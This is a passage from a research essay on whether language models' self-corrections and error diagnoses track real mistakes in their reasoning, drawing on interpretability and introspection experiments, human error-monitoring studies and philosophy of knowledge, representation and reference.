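| Blend in activations from a right attempt, half and half | Falls from 65% to 0% | Falls from 33% to 7% |

The second row is effectively another control for difficulty, because all 12 attempts are at the same problem. About nine times in ten, at least one attempt was correct. A probe that separated right from wrong attempts as well as 0.95 suggests would usually have picked a correct one, but this probe did little or no better than choosing at random.

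Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The first three rows support the weaker claim that the signal is hard to use. The last row is poor evidence because blending in activations from another attempt disrupts everything the activations represent, not just the error signal. Phan and colleagues showed with their critique vector that some directions related to errors do affect answers. None of the four interventions tested whether changing the signal changes what a model writes about its errors, which is what matters for self-diagnosis.

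### A feature that responds at the error

An informal experiment on the same R1 distillation came closer to finding a signal tied to a particular place in the trace. The experimenter cut the model's traces off about halfway through and made a copy of each with the last number changed to a wrong one. The experimenter then averaged the difference in activations between the faulty and clean versions to get a direction. Holding the activations at a high value along this direction could make the model "correct" text that had no mistake, and holding them at a low value could make it continue past a mistake.

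The direction was already active at the wrong number, before the model could write "wait". In the model's unedited traces, the direction was sometimes strongly active at a clear error that the model never corrected. This is better evidence than the probe's that the model detects errors it doesn't report, because the activity coincided with the error itself.

But the experimenter kept only the 44% of pairs in which the wrong number made words such as "Wait" and "But" much more likely. The direction may therefore represent readiness to revise as much as the presence of an error. Nobody measured how often it was active at sound steps or inactive at faulty ones. The planted error was also always the most recent number, so the model never had to trace a wrong result back to an earlier mistake. Activity along the direction faded as the text went on. If the same happens in other traces, little might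 remain by the time an error in the multiplication shows up as 9.22 sets.

### Confidence that stays high at the error

In Theron's study of stated confidence, four models without reasoning training gave two percentages after every step, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence in all the steps so far. At the first error, their confidence in all the steps so far still averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model.

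Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence in the work so far fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The other three models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of first errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a trace, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also appear in the probe study, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.81. Those figures are not comparable with Theron's, so they do not show that the models detect errors internally and hide them. Theron used problems that each model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which limits how much a problem's difficulty can help predict errors, and asked whether individual steps were on track. The probe study compared whole traces across problems of all kinds.

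Theron also replaced the confidence percentages after a faulty step with 10% or 95% and let the models continue. The models reached the right final answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with the low figure than with the high one, even though the low figure didn't identify the error. A remark that named the faulty step (such as "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error") worked better than the low figure in all four models. In three of them, the remark's advantage shrank to between 1 and 4 points when Theron instructed the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence fell below 50%. However, both cues came directly after the faulty step, so the models could get a hint about the error's location even from the number alone.

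With that instruction in place, a low figure made the models go back over their work about as often when the work was sound:

| Model | Went back after an error | Went back after sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

This shows that a decision to reconsider can depend almost entirely on a statement of doubt and hardly at all on whether there is an error. The models were following an instruction, though, so it doesn't show how they would behave if the doubt were their own. Reconsidering sound work also lowered accuracy. For Llama, the low figure reduced the share of right answers from sound beginnings by 22.8 percentage points.

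### Changing an answer without writing a diagnosis

Some models reason without writing anything, and they also revise their answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Its developers trained it to answer after any number of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

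Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and tracked its leading answer over 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of runs. When told that starfish are not fish and asked how to classify them, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

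In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. It was the second most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, because each question had four options. But the three wrong options alone account for 100% of the reversals, so a third seems to be the fairer baseline, and 72% is still well above that.

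Cui and Ye describe these reversals as "directed error correction", but the model moved to the right answer in only 52% of them and to another wrong one in the rest. The pattern in which options it abandoned also has a simpler explanation. If the option closest to the question usually takes an early lead, it will usually be the one that loses the lead, whether or not anything in the model has marked it as wrong. To test this, researchers would need to know how often that option leads early in runs that never reverse.

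The experiment shows that a model can switch answers without writing that the first was wrong. In a model that writes out its reasoning, a similar process could settle on a new answer before the model writes that a particular step was wrong. That would fit the silent corrections after planted errors. But Huginn has a different design and chooses between given options, so the experiment cannot show that the same thing happens when DeepSeek-R1 writes "wait".

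### Noticing an injected concept and misnaming it

Experiments that disturb a model's activations directly most clearly separate detecting that something is wrong from identifying what is wrong. Lindsey (2026) developed the method at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

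At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey also injected random patterns, which correspond to no known concept. At a higher strength, the model noticed them in 9 of 100 trials. It gave these patterns and reversed concept patterns names such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible order. Lindsey suspects the model made up these names, though it may have genuinely detected an injection.

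Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, systematically studied the wrong names models give to injected concepts. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported up to 53.9% of injections but named at most 13.9% correctly. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. These figures exclude garbled and irrelevant replies. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

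When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. In general, the wrong names were common words for concrete and pleasant things, whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Three further results suggest that detection and naming are separate:

- **Timing:** wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Right ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.
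- **Priming:** when the researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4.
- **Stopping early:** when they ended the injection before the model began to reply, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers.

Some of the detection is spurious, however. With an injection at one of the better layers, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any of these other questions.

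In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found features in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that make it answer "no" by default and become less active when someone disturbs its activations. When the researchers reset these features to their usual values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model begin its reply by affirming an injection, resetting the features lowered the rate at which it named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it has detected nothing.

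It is not settled that detection and naming are separate. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into an earlier turn of a conversation and asked the model about them afterwards. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), they write that they could not establish whether detection and naming share a mechanism. They think an alarm that carries no information about the concept could explain both if the injected concept also persisted in the model's activations.

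These experiments suggest how a model could name the wrong step when diagnosing an error. It might detect that something is wrong, have no information about where, and name whichever step comes most readily, just as Qwen named apples. Its diagnosis would then depend on whether the error was present but not on where it was, so in the tests on the pen trace, Remove would be high and Move near zero.

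Nobody has shown that reasoning errors work this way. An injection disturbs the model from outside, whereas a model that writes 12 × 8 = 98 does so through its ordinary processing, which may leave nothing unusual to detect. The experimenters also told the models what to look for and asked them directly, whereas a reasoning model writes "wait" without being told or asked. Lederman and Mahowald had also switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Finally, a model can reread the text that contains the source of a reasoning error, but it can't look up an injected concept this way.

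### What people report about their own errors

People can also respond to an error and give the wrong account of it. Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, asked experienced typists to copy words while a program secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. In their reports, the typists tended to accept blame for the inserted errors and take credit for the corrected words. But their typing slowed after their own errors, even ones the program had fixed, and did not slow after inserted ones.

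An inserted typing error resembles a planted error in a trace, but the typists could also draw on the movements their fingers had made, whatever the screen showed. A model has no such information. When an experimenter changes 96 to 108 and lets the model continue, the model computes its activations from the changed text, and nothing remains of the computation that produced 96.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more like the typing study. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word, it said the word was intended. The model's answer therefore depended on more than the text, whereas the typists mostly relied on what the screen showed.

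Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, used electrodes to compare brain activity after errors that people did and did not notice. Twelve students had to look away from a stimulus that appeared to one side, which is hard because the eyes tend to jump towards it. After each attempt, the students judged whether they had made a mistake.

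The *error negativity*, a negative wave that begins almost immediately after an error, appeared whether or not the students had noticed the error. The *error positivity*, a later wave, was much larger after errors they had noticed. The students almost always corrected the unnoticed errors at once, a human counterpart to silent correction.

Dumsky (2025) says studies often find a larger error positivity after reported errors, but the paper's title, *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, states that people can notice an error without the early wave. *Kognitive und somatische Komponenten*, a German-language work on the subject, calls the evidence on brain activity and error awareness highly inconsistent.

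The probe of Yuan and colleagues is not equivalent to the brain's error negativity. Error negativity follows one particular movement, so its timing indicates which action went wrong, while the probe gives a single score for a whole trace. The students also said explicitly that they had made no mistake, whereas a model that continues without comment has made no such judgement and might acknowledge the error if asked.

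In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers favoured the pairs further to the right. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had influenced them, nearly all denied it. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with this work because the models they tested also seemed to respond to a real cause and then make up an account of it.

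Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Most swaps went unnoticed, and people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

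In this case the participants gave an explanation without detecting anything, so they resemble a model that defends a planted step more than one that detects an error and blames the wrong place. An observer also can't check a preference the way anyone can check 12 × 8. The most important difference for both experiments is that the shoppers and the people with the photographs were explaining choices they had already made, so their explanations could not change those choices. A model usually names the faulty step before repairing it, so a made-up reason becomes part of the text it continues from.

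## Whether a mislocated correction still tracks the error

If a model attributes a multiplication mistake to the subtraction, its diagnosis is false. The model may still have responded to the mistake, if it would have gone straight on to its answer had the product been correct. Whether that counts as tracking the error depends on what tracking requires, and philosophers working on knowledge, perception, language and self-monitoring have given several answers. Most of these apply to the pen example, though they often concern different parts of the same remark.

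### Sensitivity to an error and to its place

The philosophical use of "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, reprinted in shortened form from his 1981 book, asks what knowledge requires beyond a belief that happens to be true. A person S knows that p if:

1. p is true
2. S believes that p
3. if p were not true, S would not believe it
4. if p were true, S would believe it

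A belief that meets the third and fourth conditions tracks the truth. The fourth adds something even when p is true and S believes it, because it also covers slightly different situations in which p is still true. In Nozick's example, psychologists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank and make him believe that he is in a tank. If he were not in the tank, he would not believe it, so the third condition holds. But the psychologists could have given him any other belief, including that he was not in a tank, so the fourth fails.

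An experimenter can plant the error 12 × 8 = 98 in a model's reasoning trace and then add "Wait, I made a mistake" in the model's voice. The added sentence is true, and the experimenter would not have put it in a trace without errors. But the experimenter could have written "All correct so far" after the same error, so the added sentence does not depend on whether the model noticed it.

Replacing "believes" with "announces" lets us apply the conditions to a model without deciding whether it has beliefs. For the claim that the trace contains an error, the third condition requires few announcements when there is no error, and the fourth requires many when there is one. The Remove test score is the announcement rate with an error minus the rate without one. A model that announces 30% of real errors and never announces one that isn't there scores 0.30, because it meets the third condition but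 mostly fails the fourth.

The claim that the error is in the subtraction is false, so it fails the first condition. A mislocated diagnosis can therefore track whether there is an error, but it can't be knowledge of where the error is.

A diagnosis that blames the wrong step can still depend on where the error is. Suppose a model always blames the step after the origin. When the multiplication is wrong, it blames the subtraction, and when the subtraction is wrong, it blames the division. Its score on the Move test is 0 − 1 = −1. Every diagnosis is false, but a reader who knew the pattern could find the origin by going back one step. The model tracks the error's location in this report's sense, because its response would have differed had the error been elsewhere. A score near zero is therefore worse for a reader trying to find the error than a strongly negative one.

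Tracking also depends on the surroundings. In an example that Nozick discusses, Henry drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. If the area is full of papier-mâché imitations that he could not tell from real barns, he does not know that it is a barn, even though his eyesight is unchanged. Similarly, the answer 9.22 in the pen problem is a good sign of a mistake if all the problems in a benchmark have whole-number answers. If many have fractional answers, a model that treats fractions as a sign of error will also flag correct work, so the same model tracks errors in one benchmark and not in the other.

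Nozick also ties his conditions to the method a person used to form the belief. Applied to a model, this would excuse some phantom errors. A model might sometimes announce an error because a result looks impossible, and at other times write "wait, I made a mistake" out of habit. If the first method is sensitive to errors, the announcements it produces track them, whatever the model writes out of habit. That is a fair way to assess the mechanism, but a reader usually sees only the sentence, which can be the same in both cases. To decide how far to trust it, the reader needs to know how often such announcements are correct across both methods.

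Nozick's account has many critics as a theory of knowledge. In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Barrington (2020) gives 13 counterexamples meant to show problems with the role causation plays in the account. These matter less here, because a model's response can depend on an error without amounting to knowledge of it.

### Origin, exposure or inconsistency

Suppose that 9.22 triggers an internal state that leads the model to write "wait". That state might represent the wrong product, the impossible number of sets, or just that something doesn't fit. If it represents the impossible number, a model that points to the division may be correctly reporting what made it write "wait", even though the error began elsewhere.

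The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a state can be about something and also be wrong about it. If a signal means only what reliably causes it, it can never be wrong. Feser (2010) summarises Dretske's solution with a faulty doorbell. When the bell rings by itself, people still take the ringing to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate this, and so the ringing misrepresents the situation. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske thought biological needs could supply functions without a designer.

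His example is a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it, which in the northern hemisphere pull it towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. Whether its magnetic sense has misfired depends on what that sense represents. If it represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, it was wrong. If it represents the direction of the local magnetic field, it was right and the bacterium was unlucky. The alarm in the pen trace raises the same question, where the multiplication corresponds to the distant water and 9.22 to the nearby field.

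Ruth Millikan holds that what a signal represents depends on what its receivers do with it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in a book on biology and philosophy, explains her view with the alarm calls of monkeys, who run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The caller is the signal's producer and the monkey that responds is its consumer. Each call represents the circumstance in which the consumer's response would help it survive, so the call that sends monkeys into trees means a leopard. Karen Neander instead emphasised what the producing mechanism has the function of responding to. On her view, a toad's prey detector represents something small, dark and moving, even though the toad needs food.

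The two approaches can disagree about the pen trace. If the alarm's function is to make the model start again, then on a consumer-based account the alarm is about whatever makes starting again worthwhile, which is an error anywhere in the working. On a producer-based account, the alarm is about 9.22 if the mechanism behind it has the function of responding to numbers of the wrong kind. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing the alarm's function, and for a neural network the obvious place to look is training. Outcome reward reinforces alarms that lead to right answers, which favours the first description. But models learn much of the vocabulary of doubt by imitating text, and this argument does not apply to what they learn that way.

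It is easier to find out what the alarm responds to. Changing the number of broken pens separates the error from the odd result:

| | The last line gives 9.22 | The last line gives 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication wrong | 15 broken: 98, 83, 9.22 | 17 broken: 98, 81, 9 |
| Everything right | 13 broken: 96, 83, 9.22 | 15 broken: 96, 81, 9 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model announces an error in 80% of continuations in the top left cell, 15% in the top right, 70% in the bottom left and 10% in the bottom right. The fraction raises the rate by 65 points when the multiplication is wrong and by 60 when everything is right. The wrong product raises it by 10 points with the fraction and 5 without it. This model responds almost entirely to the exposure. The Remove test would not detect this, because it compares only the top left and bottom right cells, which gives a difference of 0.70.

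Adding to the question that the last set may be incomplete would show whether the model is responding to the fraction or to the conflict. The value 9.22 would still be a fraction, but it would no longer conflict with anything. If the model still said something was wrong, it was responding to the fraction, and otherwise to the conflict.

Few mislocated diagnoses turn out to be correct, even if the alarm is about the step that exposed the error. In the pen trace that step is the division, so a diagnosis that blames the subtraction is still wrong under this reading. The reading helps only partly when the model writes "I got the division wrong". The model was right to be alarmed at that step, but its statement is false because it means that the model divided badly, and 83 ÷ 9 is 9.22, as the model calculated.

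Reading content off causes too freely would make some errors impossible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like those of Dretske and Millikan have trouble allowing for experiences that are always wrong in the same way. For instance, people consistently see objects as coloured, but objects might have no colours. Similarly, a model might name the exposure every time it should name the origin. If its diagnoses were about whatever they reliably go with, they would all be true, and naming the exposure would not count as a mistake. This is a good reason to use theories of content to decide what the alarm is about, but to judge the sentence by the ordinary meaning of its words.

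### Referring to an error while misdescribing it

A speaker can misdescribe something and still refer to it. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) imagines a party guest who sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the guest has still asked about a particular man, and someone can answer. Donnellan calls this the referential use of a description. In the attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. Suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that someone at the annual party is drinking a martini and asks the same question. He has nobody in particular in mind, so if nobody is drinking a martini, his question has no straightforward answer.

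"My mistake in the subtraction" could work like the guest's description. The model would then have referred to its real mistake, 98, but wrongly placed it in the subtraction. In Donnellan's example of an order, someone says "Bring me the book on the table" when the only book is beside the table. A helper can fulfil the order if the speaker meant that particular book, but not if the speaker meant whatever book was on the table. A model that blames the subtraction but goes straight to correcting 98 is like a helper who brings the book from beside the table, while a model that redoes 98 − 15 and finds nothing wrong is like a helper who looks only on the table.

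Donnellan distinguishes four outcomes when someone points out a distant "man carrying a walking stick". They match four things that can happen when a model points out a mistake:

| What is really there | Counterpart in the pen trace |
|---|---|
| A man with a walking stick | A real mistake in the step named |
| A man with an umbrella | A real mistake in another step |
| A rock that looks like a man | A real oddity that is no mistake, such as 9.22 when 13 pens were broken |
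| Nothing, only a trick of the light | No mistake and nothing odd, as after 96, 81 and 9 |

The last two rows are phantom errors. In the third row, the model noticed something real in the passage but misjudged it, so a reader who checks the passage will learn why the model stopped. In the fourth row, Donnellan thinks the speaker may have failed to refer to anything.

A vaguer remark, such as "One of these steps must be wrong," avoids misdescribing the error, but it doesn't single out a step, even when exactly one step fits it. Donnellan gives a similar example, in which someone predicts in 1960 that the Republican candidate of 1964 will be a conservative. The description turned out to fit Barry Goldwater, but the speaker was not talking about him. A model can likewise make a true statement about the faulty step without knowing which step it is.

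In his reply, *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Saul Kripke separates what the speaker refers to from what the words refer to. The distinction builds on a more general one between what a speaker means and what a sentence means. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a burglar who says the police are around the corner and means it is time to leave. In *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, Smit (2018) adds a third kind of reference, to the object the speaker seems to have in mind, judging by the cues available to everyone at the time.

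Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, doubts that there is more than one kind of reference. Whether or not Bianchi is right, scoring a self-diagnosis against the trace means judging its words, and by that standard "the subtraction" is wrong. Smit's kind of reference is the most useful for someone reading a trace as the model writes it. If the model has just written "98 looks odd", the reader has a cue that the diagnosis that follows refers to the product, even if it names the subtraction. A correction of 98 three lines later comes too late to be a cue, although it may be evidence of what led to the diagnosis.

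Donnellan's guest can look at the man, but it is less clear what connects a model to 98 when it writes "the subtraction". Philosophers have proposed that people think about an object by having in mind properties that only it has, or that the object must play the right part in producing the thought. The second proposal is too weak if any causal role counts. The numbers 83 and 9.22 both come from 98, so 98 is among the causes of any remark they prompt. Every diagnosis after the error would then refer to 98, even a pure guess.

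A stricter requirement is that the model's next steps depend on 98 itself, not just on the later numbers. The original trace and the version with the error moved to the subtraction both contain 83 and 9.22. If the model blames the subtraction in both, but goes straight to correcting 98 in the first and 83 in the second, its repairs track the error's location even though its stated diagnosis does not. A model that recalculates from the top also replaces the wrong number in each version, so only repairs that skip the sound steps count as evidence.

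### Monitoring that describes nothing

Some philosophers think self-monitoring can be useful without describing anything. The dispute over this view grew out of experiments in which animals can answer a question for a reward or opt out. Animals that opt out mainly when they would have answered wrongly seem to know when they don't know the answer.

Langland-Hassan describes the disagreement in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*. Peter Carruthers and Josef Perner think metacognition requires thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts such as *belief* or *doubt*, so these tests may not show it. Joëlle Proust thinks metacognition can occur without such concepts, and without the animal representing its own mental states. She suggests a mechanism that compares the confidence an agent expected to have with the confidence it has built up so far, and uses the difference to guide what the agent does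 next. The mechanism doesn't have to represent what the task is about.

On Proust's view, a model that stops at 9.22 and rechecks its work is monitoring itself successfully if the error signal that stopped it tends to occur when the work is going badly and leads to better results. Saying "I got the subtraction wrong" is a separate attempt to put that signal into words. A model can therefore monitor itself well and still name the wrong step as the error, or correct the error without describing it.

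Carruthers objects that states about the world are enough to explain this behaviour. If an animal has two weak and nearly balanced judgements about a display, a moderate reward for opting out may be the most attractive choice, and the animal can choose it without representing that it is uncertain. The pen trace fits this explanation well. "A shop can't pack 9.22 sets" is a thought about pens. Even "12 × 8 is not 98" is about numbers, and a model could act on it without representing anything about its own reasoning.

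The wording of a correction doesn't show whether it tracks the error. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires that a report, to count as introspection, come from the model's representations of its own task-related states, for example that it guessed an answer. The paper points out that processes with and without such representations can produce identical reports. A model can learn to write "I made a mistake", which has the form of a statement about itself, whenever two numbers conflict.

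Part of the disagreement between Proust and Carruthers may be about what to call "metacognition". In a comment on Proust's blog post *How does metacognition work?*, a reader who shares her view says it may not be far from Carruthers's. The reader notes that on both views, people have no direct access to the contents of their mental states and have to infer them. Both views can accept that in the pen trace, an oddity leads to an alarm and the alarm leads to a second look. They differ over whether the alarm is already about the model.

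Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, suggests that it might be, even in simple systems. A reward prediction error is a learning signal found in the brain and used in machine learning. If *V* is the reward an agent expects and *r* the reward it gets, the signal and the resulting update are:

δ = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + αδ

If the expected reward is 5, the actual reward is 8 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the prediction error δ is 3 and the expectation rises to 5.3. The error signal is plausibly about another representation, the expectation, because it is positive when the expectation was too low and its function is to correct it. This involves no concept of belief. Shea also considers how someone might argue that the signal represents less than this, and others see prediction errors as internal evaluations that represent nothing.

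If the signal does represent the expectation, it has an advantage over the alarm in the pen trace, because the circuit delivers δ to the expectation that needs changing and the error doesn't have to be located separately. In the pen trace, the mismatch is between 9.22 and a whole number, and three earlier results could be responsible. The alarm may correctly indicate that something the model wrote is wrong without indicating where. A mislocated diagnosis then arises when the model has to locate the error by other means.

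### When a self-report is about the model

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a modest standard for self-reports. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In one of their two examples, Google's Gemini was asked how it wrote a poem about elephants and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. The description probably imitated what human writers say.

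The other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. It correctly answered "low" after a plain factual sentence and "high" after a strange one about hordes and quivering scents. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

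In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider this too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. They require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also repeated the sampling temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always called their temperature high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance on either.

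A model's self-diagnosis usually relies on evidence available to others, since any model that receives the trace can find the wrong product in it. For a report to count as introspection, Lindsey requires the causal link between the report and the state it describes to be internal. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies this requirement by ruling out reports that a model infers from oddities in its earlier output. By these standards, noticing that 12 × 8 is not 98 is ordinary checking rather than introspection. Comșa and Shanahan would presumably be more lenient, since they accept reasoning about one's own earlier text, including a hidden inner monologue.

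The model can still track the error. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which a person knows about in a way that others can't. An arithmetic mistake on the page is not private in this sense. If the model finds the mistake by rereading, its diagnosis depends on the mistake as much as an outside checker's would.

Lindsey's criteria are still useful for mislocated diagnoses because they separate accuracy from grounding. A report is grounded if it would change when the thing it describes changed. The model that always blames the step after the error's origin gives reports that are grounded but inaccurate, while one that always blames the subtraction is never grounded, even when it is accurate. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* measures something close to this distinction for disturbances in a model's activations, by scoring correct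 answers of "none" separately from reports of the correct position.

### Verdicts on the six continuations

A single continuation can't show what the model would have done otherwise, so the verdicts below rest on two assumptions. The first is that the odd 9.22 triggered the remark or correction in the five faulty traces, and that the model would have continued normally if the work had been sound. The second is that the phantom error comes from a different model, one that expresses doubt out of habit.

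| Continuation | Tracks that there is an error | Tracks where it is | Alarm | What the remark refers to | Monitoring (Proust) | Self-report (Comșa and Shanahan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right step blamed, error repaired | Yes | Yes, if the blame moves with the error | Correct | The real mistake | Works | Passes |
| Subtraction blamed, everything recalculated | Yes | No, unless the blame is wrong in a regular way | Correct | The real mistake, if the model had picked out 98; otherwise a sound step | Works | Passes for the doubt, fails for the step |
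| Subtraction blamed, nothing changed | At first | No, with the same exception | Correct | The subtraction | Stops too early | Passes for the doubt, fails for the step |
| Division blamed, answer rounded | Yes | No, only the exposure | Correct | The odd result, misdescribed | Treats the symptom | Passes for the doubt, fails for the step |
| Silent correction | In what the model does | Unclear | Correct | Nothing | Works | No report to judge |
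| Phantom error | No | No | Absent or false | A sound step | Needless check | Passes only if it reports a real doubt |

In the third continuation, the model loses track of an error it had detected. Nozick discusses a related case from Gilbert Harman, in which a dictator has been killed and the newspapers report it, then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but doesn't know it, because the denials would have changed their mind. The model that rechecks 98 − 15 is like someone who did read the denials. It finds that the subtraction is correct and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong. Mislocating the error therefore leads the model not only to misdescribe it but also to drop a justified doubt.

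In the second continuation the same false remark costs nothing, because the model redoes every step.

### Solving again without tracking

A corrected answer doesn't show that the model tracked its error, because re-solving the problem blindly can also correct it. A model that started over on every third problem could fix many mistakes without tracking any of them.

If a model restarts mainly after faulty traces, its decision to restart depends on the error, even though the recalculation does not. Neither tracks the error if the model restarts about as often after sound traces, as Theron's models did when a low confidence figure prompted them to re-examine their work.

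A model can also detect an error by solving the problem again. If it gets 9 the second time, it can compare that with the earlier 9.22 and conclude that at least one attempt went wrong. If it then compares the attempts line by line, it can locate the mistake where one has 96 and the other has 98. To test whether the model makes this comparison, a researcher could first replace the original attempt with a correct one. If the model still reports a mistake in that attempt, it was not comparing the two.

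### An inconsistency detector is not yet a self-monitor

A spreadsheet can flag a column that doesn't add up without monitoring itself. If the alarm in the pen trace does only this, the model may track an error without tracking it as its own. Planted errors show why the difference matters. When an experimenter writes 12 × 8 = 108 and the model answers "Wait, I made a mistake", it has found a real error but wrongly attributed it to itself.

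Comșa and Shanahan raise the more basic difficulty that any model can receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had taken part. They suggest we could think of a model as starting afresh at each turn. If so, "I" in a self-diagnosis may refer to little more than the text the model is continuing.

Ownership of a mistake still matters in practice, because my own mistake gives me a reason to doubt other work I did the same way, and someone else's doesn't. To test this, researchers could show a model the same faulty multiplication, once as its own work and once as another model's, and each time ask it to check a second multiplication it had written. A model that tracked the error as its own would check more carefully in the first case. Tsui's comparison of errors in the user's message and in the model's reply varied the apparent author, but it measured recovery from the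 error itself.

Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish their own output by more than the text. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", changing a model's activations changed whether it said it had meant to write the word. But the model was answering a direct question about its intentions, and an unprompted "wait, I made a mistake" may not rely on anything similar. For now, experiments with planted errors can show that a model tracks errors, but not that it tracks them as its own.

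### People also get the place wrong

Requiring a correction to locate the error exactly is too strict a standard for detection, because much ordinary human monitoring would fail it. Someone having a heart attack may feel pain in the left arm, and a driver may hear a rattle on the wrong side of the car, but both have detected a real problem. The typists who took the blame for errors that a program had inserted would also fail this standard.

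Requiring a correction to name the right step is not too strict a test of knowing what the error was. A doctor who treats a patient's arm when the problem is elsewhere makes a serious mistake, even if she knows that something is wrong. Knowing what the error was also requires naming the right kind of fault. A model that correctly points to the multiplication, but says it misread the number of boxes when it only miscalculated, has still misdiagnosed the error.

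People can also report partial information honestly, as when a driver says that a rattle comes from somewhere at the back. In the pen trace, "something went wrong before the division" is true and would direct a reader to two steps instead of three, while "I got the subtraction wrong" is more precise but false. If the model had no evidence favouring the subtraction over the multiplication, its fault was claiming more than it had detected.

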